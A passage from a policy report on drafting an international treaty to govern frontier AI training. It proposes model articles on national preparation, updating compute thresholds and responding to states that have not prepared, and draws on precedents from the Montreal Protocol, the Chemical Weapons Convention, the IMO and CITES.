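Setting a lower threshold that triggers preparation spares governments from paying evaluators before there is work for them, if the gap between the preparation and action thresholds matches the time needed to prepare. It fails if one model crosses both thresholds at once, or if a government treats the lower threshold as permission to do nothing before it is reached. Drafters should use it for staff and equipment, which a government can hire and buy quickly, but never for the statute.

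### Proof, practice and help

Instead of imposing a duty, a treaty can make readiness a condition of joining:

> A State may ratify this Agreement only by depositing, with its instrument of ratification, the text of the laws that enable it to collect reports, obtain access to models and suspend training.

Such a clause doesn't oblige any state to legislate, since an unready state can stay out of the treaty, so it works only if governments want to join. Another weakness is that the depositary, usually a UN official, checks only that an instrument is in proper form and doesn't assess whether a statute would stop a training run.

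Readiness could instead be a condition of benefits. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify states' compliance with AI standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They also cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and others that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members enjoy a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. A drafter could go one step further:

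> A Party shall approve exports of advanced AI chips to another Party only if the Technical Body has certified that Party's implementing laws.

This would make finance ministries take the duty seriously. It would have less influence on a country that makes its own chips, and certifiers would be under pressure to approve a country with a large market even if its law was poor.

Practice exercises are cheaper. Miotti's requirement to test emergency plans is a good start, and the following version adds the legal check it lacks:

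> Within six months, and then every year, each Party shall practise suspending a training run under the law it would use in an emergency, with an outside observer present. It shall report how long the suspension took and any legal obstacle.

The official who signs the practice order has to cite a statute, so the exercise should reveal any missing legal power. Halting a real run on 100,000 chips for an hour would waste $200,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, so most exercises would use a small run or a simulation. Exercises fail when participants know the plan in advance, so the observer should choose the day.

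Finally, some governments will need help and more time:

> A Party that has no data centre with more than 1,000 advanced AI chips may take a further 24 months to adopt its licensing law, but shall adopt it before any such data centre opens. The other Parties shall pay for a model law, training and shared testing.

One thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would need nearly ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the exemption is fairly safe for large runs, but less safe if someone improves a downloaded model. The extension should cover only licensing, because a government needs the power to order a suspension in either case. Richer states will try to replace "shall pay for" with "shall endeavour to support". If they succeed, the poorer states can fairly ask for a weaker verb in their own obligations.

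### Two sentences against silence

None of these clauses should depend on a reader's view of when the treaty's main duties begin. One sentence can settle that:

> The duties in this Article apply whether or not any model has crossed a threshold, and whether or not any developer or data centre operates in the Party's territory.

Writing the duty to prepare into the text removes most of the room to read the licensing duty as starting only after the threshold is crossed. It adds no work for a government that already meant to prepare, so an objection usefully suggests that a delegation may not intend to. However, it does not set a deadline if the treaty lacks one.

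The other sentence deals with a side effect of listing duties. Once a treaty names five preparatory steps, a state may argue that the negotiators rejected a sixth:

> The measures listed in this Article are a minimum. The list does not imply that a Party may omit any other measure it needs to perform this Agreement.

This wording is meant only to stop a lawyer from citing the list as evidence that unlisted preparation isn't required. It is too vague to prove, for example, that a state should have hired ten more evaluators. Finance ministries may dislike it because it leaves the full cost open.

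### Objections

Many governments will ask why they should regulate an industry they don't have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no law, guidance or strategy within its scope in South Africa. The government had withdrawn a draft national AI policy in April, but the country's president still endorsed the September call for control of frontier models. South Africa would have to draft its rules from scratch while parliament had more pressing bills to consider.

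At first, such a country would need only a short statute and a few officials, not its own testing laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for regional AI safety institutes to serve countries without one. The leaders behind the call also wanted countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Preparing would still cost money even with this help. Developers' home countries should bear most of that cost, since they gain when developers can't easily escape the rules by moving elsewhere.

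A more troubling objection is that governments could abuse the powers or use them too early. An official who can freeze a model on incomplete evidence could use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Scher and colleagues concede that centralising computing and tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends. They recommend multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency, and argue that a race to superintelligence is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of it. That argument won't reassure someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away.

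Limits in the statute are a better answer. A dormant licence is relatively easy to protect from abuse, because officials can use it only after an international body has made a determination. The emergency freeze is riskier because it comes before that determination. It should cover one named model, go before a court within days, and lapse unless the government has notified the treaty body. Some risk of abuse would remain in countries where courts do not check the executive, and treaty wording is unlikely to remove it.

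Conditions on ratification would also delay the treaty's entry into force. If 30 states must ratify it and each must first pass a law, an AI system might cross the capability threshold before the treaty binds anyone. This is a good reason to require only the core powers at ratification and leave licensing for later. States could also use Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which lets them apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A government could then start sharing reports it already has the power to collect, but provisional application would not give it new powers over companies.

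The remaining objection is that a short agreement now is worth more than a complete one later. Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement "may be near impossible". In the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Sacks argued that the two leaders needed only to create political space by acknowledging the risks. Trump and Xi went a little further and agreed on an incident channel. The Tribune called the channel, which has no threshold, "a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up". The channel is still worth having, because officials can negotiate the threshold later.

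Short agreements have a mixed record on substance. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, credited the Council of Europe's convention with useful flexibility, but expected its exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit its effect. The study of twenty jurisdictions included eight that had negotiated or signed the convention, and doing so had not given any of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. A government that signs a broad text may also think it has dealt with the issue.

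It is better to make preparation the subject of the short agreement. States could first agree to name authorities, collect reports and have the power to suspend training, then negotiate the action threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report similar advice from Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who would list the later protocols in a framework convention from the start, with timelines for negotiating them. Finke recommends a similar order for relaxing limits on AI, in which a new organisation would first have a fixed period to work out the conditions.

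A preparatory agreement would also be easier to verify than a limit on training. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News that the United States could neither trust China nor check its compliance with AI commitments. Foreign lawyers can at least read a published statute and see whether it lets officials stop a training run, though they can't be sure that officials will use that power.

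### A model article

The following article fits the determination procedure set out earlier, including the freeze on a suspected model. The numbers are illustrative.

> **Preparation.**
>
> (1) *Start.* This Article applies to a Party as soon as this Agreement binds it, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold and whether or not any developer or data centre operates in its territory.
>
> (2) *Core powers.* Each Party shall have in force laws that enable its national authority to:
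>
> (a) require developers and data-centre operators to report training runs planned above 10^24 FLOP, and any sign that a model may have reached a capability in Annex A;
>
> (b) obtain records, and access to a model for the tests in Annex A;
>
> (c) suspend at once, subject to prompt review by a court, any training, release or transfer of weights that this Agreement requires the Party to stop;
>
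> (d) impose penalties sufficient to deter the largest developers; and
>
> (e) share information in confidence with the Technical Body.
>
> (3) *Ratification.* A State shall deposit the text of these laws, and the name of its national authority, with its instrument of ratification.
>
> (4) *Licensing.* Within 24 months, each Party shall have in force a law for licensing the training that this Agreement covers, and the rules and staff needed to apply it. Officials shall use that law only while a determination is in effect.
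>
> (5) *Interim rule.* If the licensing duty begins before a Party can issue licences, that Party shall prohibit the training that requires a licence until it can issue them.
>
> (6) *Exercises.* Within six months, and then every year, each Party shall practise a suspension under its own law before an outside observer, and send the results to the Technical Body.
>
> (7) *Assistance.* A Party with no data centre above 1,000 advanced AI chips has 48 months under paragraph 4, but shall comply before any such data centre opens. The other Parties shall pay for a model law, staff training and shared testing.
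>
> (8) *Other measures.* This Article sets a minimum and does not excuse a Party from any other measure it needs to perform this Agreement.

### A crossing in the eighth month

Suppose the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2029. On 1 September a developer in a member country finds that its new model gives novices unusual help with dangerous laboratory work, and reports this to the national authority. The government notifies the Technical Body on 4 September. The freeze must begin that day, and the Technical Body has until 2 January 2030 to decide.

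The sample clause at the start of this report, which gave states twelve months to legislate, fails in this case. On 4 September the government still has nearly four months to pass its law, so it has met every deadline but has no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

Under the model article, the government had to show its suspension law before it could join, so the authority can issue the order on 4 September. The government also had to hold a practice suspension by 1 July. That left two months to fix any problems the practice revealed, which is enough to replace a faulty form or an outdated telephone number but probably not to amend a defective statute.

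Suppose the Technical Body determines on 2 January that the model has reached the capability. The licensing duty begins at once in the developer's country and on 1 February everywhere else, but most parties have until 1 January 2031 to pass a licensing law. Meanwhile, the interim rule prohibits covered training wherever no licence exists. In some countries the ban could last eleven months or more. Developers would press hard for a licensing law, which is useful, but a parliament might rush through a lax one so that its companies could resume training before their competitors. The treaty should therefore fix the minimum licensing criteria in an annex.

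At the fastest building speed so far, a country that had no large data centre in January 2029 could have one by September, although Finke puts the construction time for the fastest planned gigawatt site at twelve months. Under paragraph 7, the country's extra time ends before the data centre opens. If the government misses that deadline as well, it still has the core power to suspend a run there.

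The test also exposes a mistake in the article. If the Technical Body misses its January deadline, the freeze continues, and the developer may apply for a provisional licence. A country without a licensing law could not grant one, so a model that nobody has found dangerous might stay frozen until 2031. Paragraph 2(c) should therefore also allow the authority to lift a suspension on the conditions in Annex B.

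Paragraph 3 has a weakness that better wording can only partly fix. Suppose the statute the government deposited lets officials suspend a model's release but not its training. The depositary would have accepted it because it was in proper form. The company could go to court on 5 September, have the order against further training lifted within days, and keep improving the model while the testers wait for access.

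## Keeping thresholds up to date after signature

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time because training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then three years after signature a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 FLOP at signature.

Capability tests also go out of date. In the sample Annex A, the comparison group has only internet search. If search engines give better AI-written answers each year, that group improves and the model's measured advantage shrinks. A threshold can also become too strict, for example if better vaccines and screening make a once-dangerous ability tolerable. Negotiators therefore need a way to both raise and lower thresholds.

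### Four ways to change a number

| Method | How a change becomes binding | Who can stop it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | States ratify again | Under some treaties, a single state | Years |
| Annex changed by vote | The parties vote, and the result binds all of them | A large enough minority | Under a year in the ozone treaty |
| Tacit acceptance | The change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object | A stated share of the parties | One to two years for objections at sea |
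| Technical body | Experts decide | Nobody, or a later vote of the parties | Days or weeks |

Full amendment is too slow for updating a numerical threshold. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs votes in favor from a majority of all parties and none against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. With 193 members, that means at least 97 ratifications, and a single government could delay the amendment indefinitely by voting yes and never ratifying. Such a high bar makes sense for changing what a treaty bans.

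Letting a technical body update the thresholds is the quickest option, but it gives parliaments the least say. The emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues is also quick, but either the United States or China can veto its use.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol* on ozone has the longest useful record of changing a treaty's numbers by vote. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust how much of a listed chemical states may produce or consume, and by when. They must base the change on periodic expert assessments and circulate the proposal six months before the meeting. They first seek consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

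A vote needs a two-thirds majority to pass. At first, that majority also had to represent half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured big users. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 (published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme) replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. The parties appear never to have needed a vote, but the rule probably affects how they bargain.

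Two rounds of adjustments to the Montreal Protocol each took effect about eight months after adoption. The parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). On 7 December 1995, they tightened the cap on a family of refrigerants by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" in a formula, according to the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date that change would bind all parties.

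This power covers only chemicals already on the lists. To add a chemical or a new kind of duty, the parties need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. In 1997 they used both routes at one meeting, adjusting the phase-out dates for some chemicals and adding the licensing duty by amendment. An AI treaty could likewise have a quick route for changing threshold numbers and a slower one for adding duties.

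### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, including adding new ones. The OPCW has 90 days from receiving a proposal to evaluate it and make a recommendation through its Executive Council. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved and takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified. The whole process takes about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties.

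Members first changed the lists after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals on 16 October 2018. McLeish recounts in *Use of novichok agents* that the Council recommended the change by consensus on 14 January 2019, though Russia dissociated itself. Russia had proposed adding five groups, but the Council declined to recommend them because members disagreed about the fifth. On 9 April Russia objected to the decision on the three countries' proposal and Burundi to the decision on Russia's, so both proposals went to the conference in November.

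Russia dropped its fifth group in September, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Consensus was not guaranteed. Two days later the same conference had to vote on its budget, which passed by 106 to 19 with 17 abstentions, according to McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no state had to ratify the new lists. They took effect on 7 June 2020 for all 193 parties, including the 39 that had not attended.

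The procedure worked, and Russia's objection probably helped produce a compromise. But the objection also added about eight months to the change, which took almost 20 months in all. If the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow almost fifteenfold in that time. An AI treaty should not let one objection cause that much delay.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

Shipping treaties once required a set share of members to accept each amendment expressly, which caused long delays, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IMO's newer conventions treat a government's silence as acceptance. Under the 1974 safety convention, as published on i-law, a technical amendment counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of members object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. Members can shorten the period to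 one year by a two-thirds vote.

Governments tolerate this method for modest changes. In spring 2026 the IMO's environment committee adopted stricter limits on ship exhaust in the north-east Atlantic, which enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

Some members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have resisted tacit acceptance for a major change, the Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In October 2025 some delegations demanded that the framework bind only after explicit acceptance. The dispute over procedure deepened the split, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee*. In February 2026 an American official warned that decisions without explicit acceptance threatened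 the organization's future. The latest talks ended on 4 December without a text, so nothing can take effect before 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Opponents disliked the cost more than the procedure, but the procedure gave them another argument. An AI treaty can reduce this risk by limiting how much tacit acceptance can change at once.

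### When a legislature has not agreed to later changes

A vote may bind a state under international law without changing what its companies must do. The dates given for a change's entry into force can also differ. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says the Novichok change entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date the OPCW gives for all parties.

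The best-known American case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end its production in developed countries by 2005, except for uses they accepted as critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also decided that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the stocks, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

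In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the EPA and held that the treaty parties' later decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce. If they were, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the Senate, and either would raise serious constitutional problems. The court gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. It reasoned that if the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed.

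The court did not rule on adjustments, because both sides agreed that the decisions in the case were not adjustments under Article 2(9). Adjustments have a firmer basis in American law than these decisions, since Congress had defined the protocol to include adjustments the parties adopt. But a company could use the court's reasoning about delegation to challenge an AI threshold that foreign governments had voted to lower. Negotiators can improve their position by putting the number in the annex and stating that changes bind every party, though this would not settle the constitutional question.

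The American statute's general definition of the protocol includes later changes, but its methyl bromide rule refers to the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Suppose an AI licensing law fixed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same way and the parties later lowered the treaty's threshold to 10^24. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need no licence under national law, and its government would be in breach of the treaty. Kiribati avoided this problem in its chemical weapons statute by defining the convention to include later annex changes that bind the country.

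For countries where an automatic link may be unconstitutional, a legislature can set a range and let a national official choose within it:

> The Secretary shall set the licensing threshold between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. Within 30 days of a change to Annex A, the Secretary shall adopt the new number or publish reasons for refusing.

The legislature has then approved every number that could apply, and a domestic official makes the decision. But the official can refuse and put the country in breach. The FRONTIER Act would not allow even this, since officials could only raise its threshold.

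### Raising or ending a limit

Most writing about thresholds concerns how to tighten them. Finke, whose July 2026 survey found no treaty with specific criteria for ending it entirely, asked instead when an agreement that caps training compute should let the cap rise. Finke proposed four tests for a condition that would relax the cap:

- **Accuracy:** it should track whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording.
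- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, from evidence they trust.
- **Sovereignty:** it should leave states a plausible way out if they change their minds.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked before.

Finke ranked accuracy as the most important of four criteria and precedent as the least important. No condition for lifting the cap did well on all four. Progress in safety research and in society's defences scored high on accuracy but low on precedent. A fixed expiry date scored high on precedent but low on accuracy, and developers could spend the final year preparing to expand. A period without AI incidents is easy to verify, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

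Finke's recommendation postpones the hardest choice. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about as fast as a frontier data centre can be built.

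Giving an institution time to work is sensible, since nobody can write good conditions today. Ending the agreement after five years unless the parties agree to continue is less convincing, because a government that wants the cap gone can reject every proposal and wait. Keeping the existing cap until the parties vote to change it would be safer, though some governments would then refuse to join without an easier exit.

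### Preparing after a threshold rises

When a threshold rises, a finance ministry may ask why the country still needs a licensing office. Suppose the largest training runs have reached an action threshold of 10^27 FLOP and the parties raise it to 10^28. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers will reach the new threshold in about 17 months. A country that repealed its law and dismissed its staff when the threshold rose might need three years to rebuild, so it would be unprepared for about 19 months after developers reached the new threshold.

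Preparatory duties should continue when the parties raise or suspend a threshold. A government could move some licensing staff to other work, but it should keep the statute, the reporting system and the power to suspend training. Reports matter most, because without them nobody can tell when the higher threshold is near. The original small quantities protocol for nuclear safeguards had this flaw.

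### A sample update clause

The following article fits the earlier samples. The numbers are illustrative.

> **Changing the thresholds.**
>
> (1) *Scope.* This Article applies to Annex A and to the reporting threshold in the Article on preparation.
>
> (2) *Review.* Every six months, the Technical Body shall publish a review of each number, even if it recommends no change.
>
> (3) *Tightening.* A tightening that the Technical Body recommends binds every Party 90 days after notice, unless more than one third of the Parties object within 60 days.
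>
> (4) *Loosening and new capabilities.* The Parties may loosen a number or add a capability by a three-quarters vote. The change binds every Party after 90 days.
>
> (5) *Urgent procedure.* If delay would leave a dangerous model uncovered, the Technical Body may tighten a number on seven days' notice. The change lasts 180 days, unless the Parties end it sooner by a two-thirds vote. The Technical Body may not renew it.
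>
> (6) *Limit.* Within any 12 months, all changes together may not move a compute threshold by more than a factor of ten, or a test threshold by more than five percentage points.
>
> (7) *Notice period.* Once a tightening takes effect, it also covers any model whose training began after the notice.
>
> (8) *Preparation.* Each Party shall keep in force a law that lets it apply changes on time. Loosening or suspending a threshold in Annex A does not affect any duty in the Article on preparation.

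Paragraph 1 corrects an oversight in the model article on preparation. That article set the reporting threshold in its main text, so only a full amendment could change it.

Paragraph 7 is necessary because training can be fast. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed completes a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. Without it, a developer could read the notice on Monday, finish the model by Wednesday and never need a licence. Paragraph 7 still lets the developer train the model that week, but requires a licence to release it or train it further once the change takes effect.

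The tenfold limit leaves enough room if efficiency improves threefold a year, and it gives legislatures some idea of what they are accepting. It would be too tight if a breakthrough improved efficiency a hundredfold, because the parties would have to wait a year for a second tenfold step or negotiate an amendment.

The United States and China would probably object most to paragraph 3, because neither could block a change alone. They might ask for a version of the shipping rule that also lets parties with half of the world's AI computing power block a change. That would probably let the United States block changes alone. A compromise would be to count such an objection only if at least three parties joined it.

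## Checking that states have prepared and responding when they have not

A duty to keep a working law in force means little unless somebody checks compliance, and the text of a statute is weak evidence that the law works. Officials may have a power but no staff to use it, or a court may lift their first order. A treaty body would learn more by sending a test alert and timing the response. If a state is unprepared, experience with other treaties suggests offering help first and then withholding something the state wants. The treaty should authorise most such penalties in advance, because general international law provides few suitable ones.

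### How CITES rates national laws

The closest precedent is a project under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, which has been in force since 1975. According to CITES's *National laws for implementation of the Convention* (2016), the project dates from 1992 and combines compliance with technical assistance. The convention's secretariat reads each member's law and asks whether it lets the government do four things:

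- name at least one authority to manage permits and one to give scientific advice
- prohibit trade that violates the convention
- penalise that trade
- confiscate specimens that people trade or possess illegally

The secretariat then places the law in one of three categories. CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) gives the count for December 2024:

| Category | National law | Members | Share |
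|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generally meets the requirements | 117 | 63% |
| 2 | Generally doesn't meet all of them | 47 | 25% |
| 3 | Generally doesn't meet them | 20 | 11% |
| Not yet rated | Member joined less than eight years ago | 1 | 1% |

The Philippines has since reached Category 1, as BFAR's *PH attains top CITES status reinforces wildlife trade* (2026) announced in July, so the current figures differ slightly.

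Members have not kept to the deadlines they set. In 2013 they told most states in Categories 2 and 3 to submit adequate measures by a committee meeting held in January 2016, according to CITES's *National laws for implementation of the Convention*. In 2019 they set a new deadline, which fell in March 2022. The decision they adopted later in 2022 asks only for measures "as soon as possible".

If a state has not passed the law that CITES requires, the Standing Committee, a smaller group of members, can warn it and then recommend that all members suspend commercial trade in listed species with it. The suspension starts after 60 days unless the state passes the law or takes "significant and substantive steps" towards it. Sierra Leone faced such a recommendation in November 2023 and had a Category 1 law by the end of 2024. Mongolia avoided suspension in 2022 and 2023 by sending reports, and CITES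 concluded that Mongolia seemed to have sent them only for that purpose. The committee recommended suspension again in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025).

Oman is the best evidence that suspension can work. Its progress report of July 2023 was identical to the one it had sent in 2020. The suspension began on 10 January 2024, and Oman adopted its law nine months later. It still lacked the regulations needed to implement the law, and its request to lift the suspension failed in committee by seven votes to five. But Oman also received more legal help than any other member in that period, so the suspension may not have been the only cause. Djibouti and Somalia, under suspension since 2004, still had no adequate law in early 2025. They probably had little wildlife trade to lose, and Somalia has also been at war.

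The share of CITES members with adequate laws is close to the two-thirds in the chemical weapons treaty, whose members have not used trade suspensions in this way. This is a reason not to expect too much of suspensions, though it doesn't show that they are useless, because the two treaties' requirements differ.

A good rating also doesn't show that a country's controls work. CITES (2025) lists Cambodia in Category 1, but when the secretariat asked for all its export permits for long-tailed macaques, Cambodia sent five samples, according to UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports*. That was too few to show whether the permits consistently identify each animal. Laos had a Category 1 law by December 2024, but CITES kept a separate suspension because Laos had failed to act against trafficking networks. The committee lifted it only on 4 November 2026,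 after inspections, arrests and seizures, as UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* reported. An AI treaty body should therefore rate the law and its use separately.

### Testing whether a power works

A reviewer should check whether the statute would authorize a specific order, such as one that stops a named company from training a named model. This would show whether the law covers only the model's release. A retired judge from the same legal system could then hear a mock challenge to the order. India's patent instructions failed a similar test. Reviewers should also compare the authority's budget with what it has spent, and its technical posts with the people who fill them.

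The next step is an unannounced test. The treaty body arranges for a developer to file a fictional report of a dangerous capability. An observer watches the national authority receive the report, notify the treaty body and prepare a suspension order. The observer then reveals the test before anyone serves the order. The IAEA already tests whether national contact points respond to messages about nuclear emergencies, but these tests don't include shutting down a reactor.

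Five indicators would cover most of what matters. The limits are illustrative:

| Indicator | Limit | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a developer's report to notice to the treaty body | 72 hours | Nobody reads the reports |
| Time from a test alert to a signed suspension order | 24 hours | Officials don't know which power to use |
| Time from a request to testers' access to a model | 14 days | The company can refuse or stall |
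| Share of large data centres that filed their last report | 100% | Operators ignore the law, or officials don't know the sites exist |
| Share of budgeted technical posts filled | 80% | The authority exists mainly on paper |

For the timed indicators, the slowest result matters more than the average. If four tests take 5, 6, 7 and 90 hours, the average of 27 hours is well within the deadline, but a real alert at the time of the fourth test would have reached the treaty body 18 hours late. The data-centre figure needs to be checked against outside evidence, such as chip sales or electricity records, because a government can't count sites it doesn't know about.

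These tests measure speed and legal authority, not judgement. A government could pass all of them and still decide not to stop its most valuable company, much as countries with high health scores handled COVID-19 badly. Publishing detailed results would also tell developers where enforcement is weakest, but the other parties need the details. IFAW, an animal welfare group, complained that the CITES secretariat often tells the Standing Committee that a state's information was sufficient without explaining what it contained. A reasonable compromise is to publish whether each state passed and give the full results to the parties in confidence.

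### Help, cautions and suspension under the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty's members adopted a procedure in 1992 for states that fail to comply. Another member or the secretariat can raise a case, and so can the state itself if it can't comply despite genuine efforts. A committee of ten members looks for a friendly solution and reports to the full meeting of the parties. The parties can provide help (including money and training), issue a formal caution, or suspend specific rights and privileges, such as those concerning trade or funding.

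Self-reporting is the procedure's best feature, because a state that expects help has a reason to admit a problem early. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the coming deadline for ending production of CFCs. The parties supported international funding for Russia but attached conditions it objected to, including limits on where it could export the chemicals. Russia closed its last CFC factories at the end of 2000, about five years late, after foreign donors helped pay for the closures.

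The parties have nearly always limited their response to help and cautions. When they caution a state, they usually warn that they may cut off its supply of the chemical in question if it doesn't return to compliance. Parties to an AI treaty could give the same warning about chips.

### What the law allows other parties to do

Unlike offering help, taking away a state's vote needs a special legal basis. Article 19 of the UN Charter is a useful model. Under it, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' worth of contributions, but the Assembly can let it vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. An AI treaty could apply the same rule and exception to a state that is late in passing the required law.

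If the treaty provides no penalties, the other parties may turn to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets them suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A state that is late in passing its licensing law would argue that the deadline is not essential to the treaty's purpose of stopping dangerous training. This argument is fairly good if no model is near the threshold and the bill is a few months late, but much weaker if the state has no law and a company there is preparing a training run that the treaty covers. Drafters can avoid most of the dispute by stating in the treaty when a missing law becomes a material breach.

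Even then, Article 60 lets the other parties suspend the treaty together only if they all agree. One party can act alone if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. A missing law in a country without data centres would hardly have that effect. Article 65 also requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

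Suspending the licensing duty would also be a poor remedy, since one country's failure to regulate dangerous models would free others to train them. Suspending only the defaulting state's benefits makes more sense, and Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on suspension.

The parties might also consider countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state comply. A government might, for example, stop performing a technology agreement with the defaulting state. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, must not involve force, and must end when the other state complies. The Commission left open whether a state not injured by the breach may take countermeasures.

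Courts apply these rules strictly. In 2008 Greece objected to what is now North Macedonia joining NATO, despite a 1995 agreement that barred the objection. It later defended itself partly by citing that country's use of a prohibited symbol. The International Court of Justice held in 2011 that the use of the symbol was not a material breach. It also rejected Greece's argument that the objection was a lawful countermeasure, because the use had ended in 2004. A government that wants to penalise another for a missing AI law should therefore give that reason at the time and lift the penalty once the law works.

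Refusing to sell chips is usually simpler. If no agreement requires the sale, the refusal is unfriendly but lawful, even if the other state has not breached any obligation. World trade rules restrict export bans but include a security exception, which governments would probably invoke. Express permission in the AI treaty would still help.

### Access to chips and models as leverage

Withholding chips suits this purpose unusually well because it reduces the danger as well as putting pressure on the government. A country that can't stop a training run is less of a threat if it has no large data centre. CITES suspensions work similarly, by stopping exports that a state can't control.

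Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this leverage. Their coalition could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, deny chips to states that stay out, and use sanctions and visa bans where needed. They reason that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. If pressure fails, their provision on protective actions allows the use of force.

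The threat should deter a government that hopes to build an AI industry and must import the chips. It would have little effect on one that has no such plans, makes its own chips or already has enough of them. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days, even if later deliveries stopped. Supplier states are also unlikely to penalise themselves, so the United States would probably keep its access to American chips even if it were as late with its AI law as it was with its chemical weapons rules.

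Expelling a country also creates problems for the other parties. A country outside the treaty no longer has to admit inspectors or report training runs, and it may turn to smugglers for chips. Its neighbours could then mistake the smuggled chips for evidence of a secret project. If drafters combined expulsion for missing laws with the MIRI provision on force, a badly governed but harmless country could become a possible target. That risk seems too great to justify expelling a country over a late statute. A state without the required law should lose access to new chips but remain a member, still fully bound to report and accept inspection.

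Cutting off access to existing models would mostly hurt hospitals and businesses that had no part in the delay, and downloaded models would keep working anyway. Companies in the penalised country could still rent computing power in other member countries, which is fairly safe because those countries' laws would cover the training.

### A graduated response

The following article separates a safeguard, which applies whatever the reason for the delay, from penalties for refusing. The numbers are illustrative.

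> **Responses to a lack of preparation.**
>
> (1) *Finding.* If a Party misses a deadline in the Article on preparation or fails two readiness tests in a row, the Technical Body shall, within 30 days, identify what is missing and decide whether the Party lacks capacity or refuses to act. Rejecting help, or leaving two requests unanswered for 60 days, counts as refusal.
>
> (2) *Safeguard.* From the finding until the Party has the required law and passes a readiness test, no Party shall allow exports of advanced AI chips to it for any data centre that would hold more than 1,000 of them.
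>
> (3) *Help.* If the Party lacks capacity, the other Parties shall provide legal drafters and funds within 60 days. The Party shall finish its preparation within 12 months of the finding, in dated steps agreed with the Technical Body.
>
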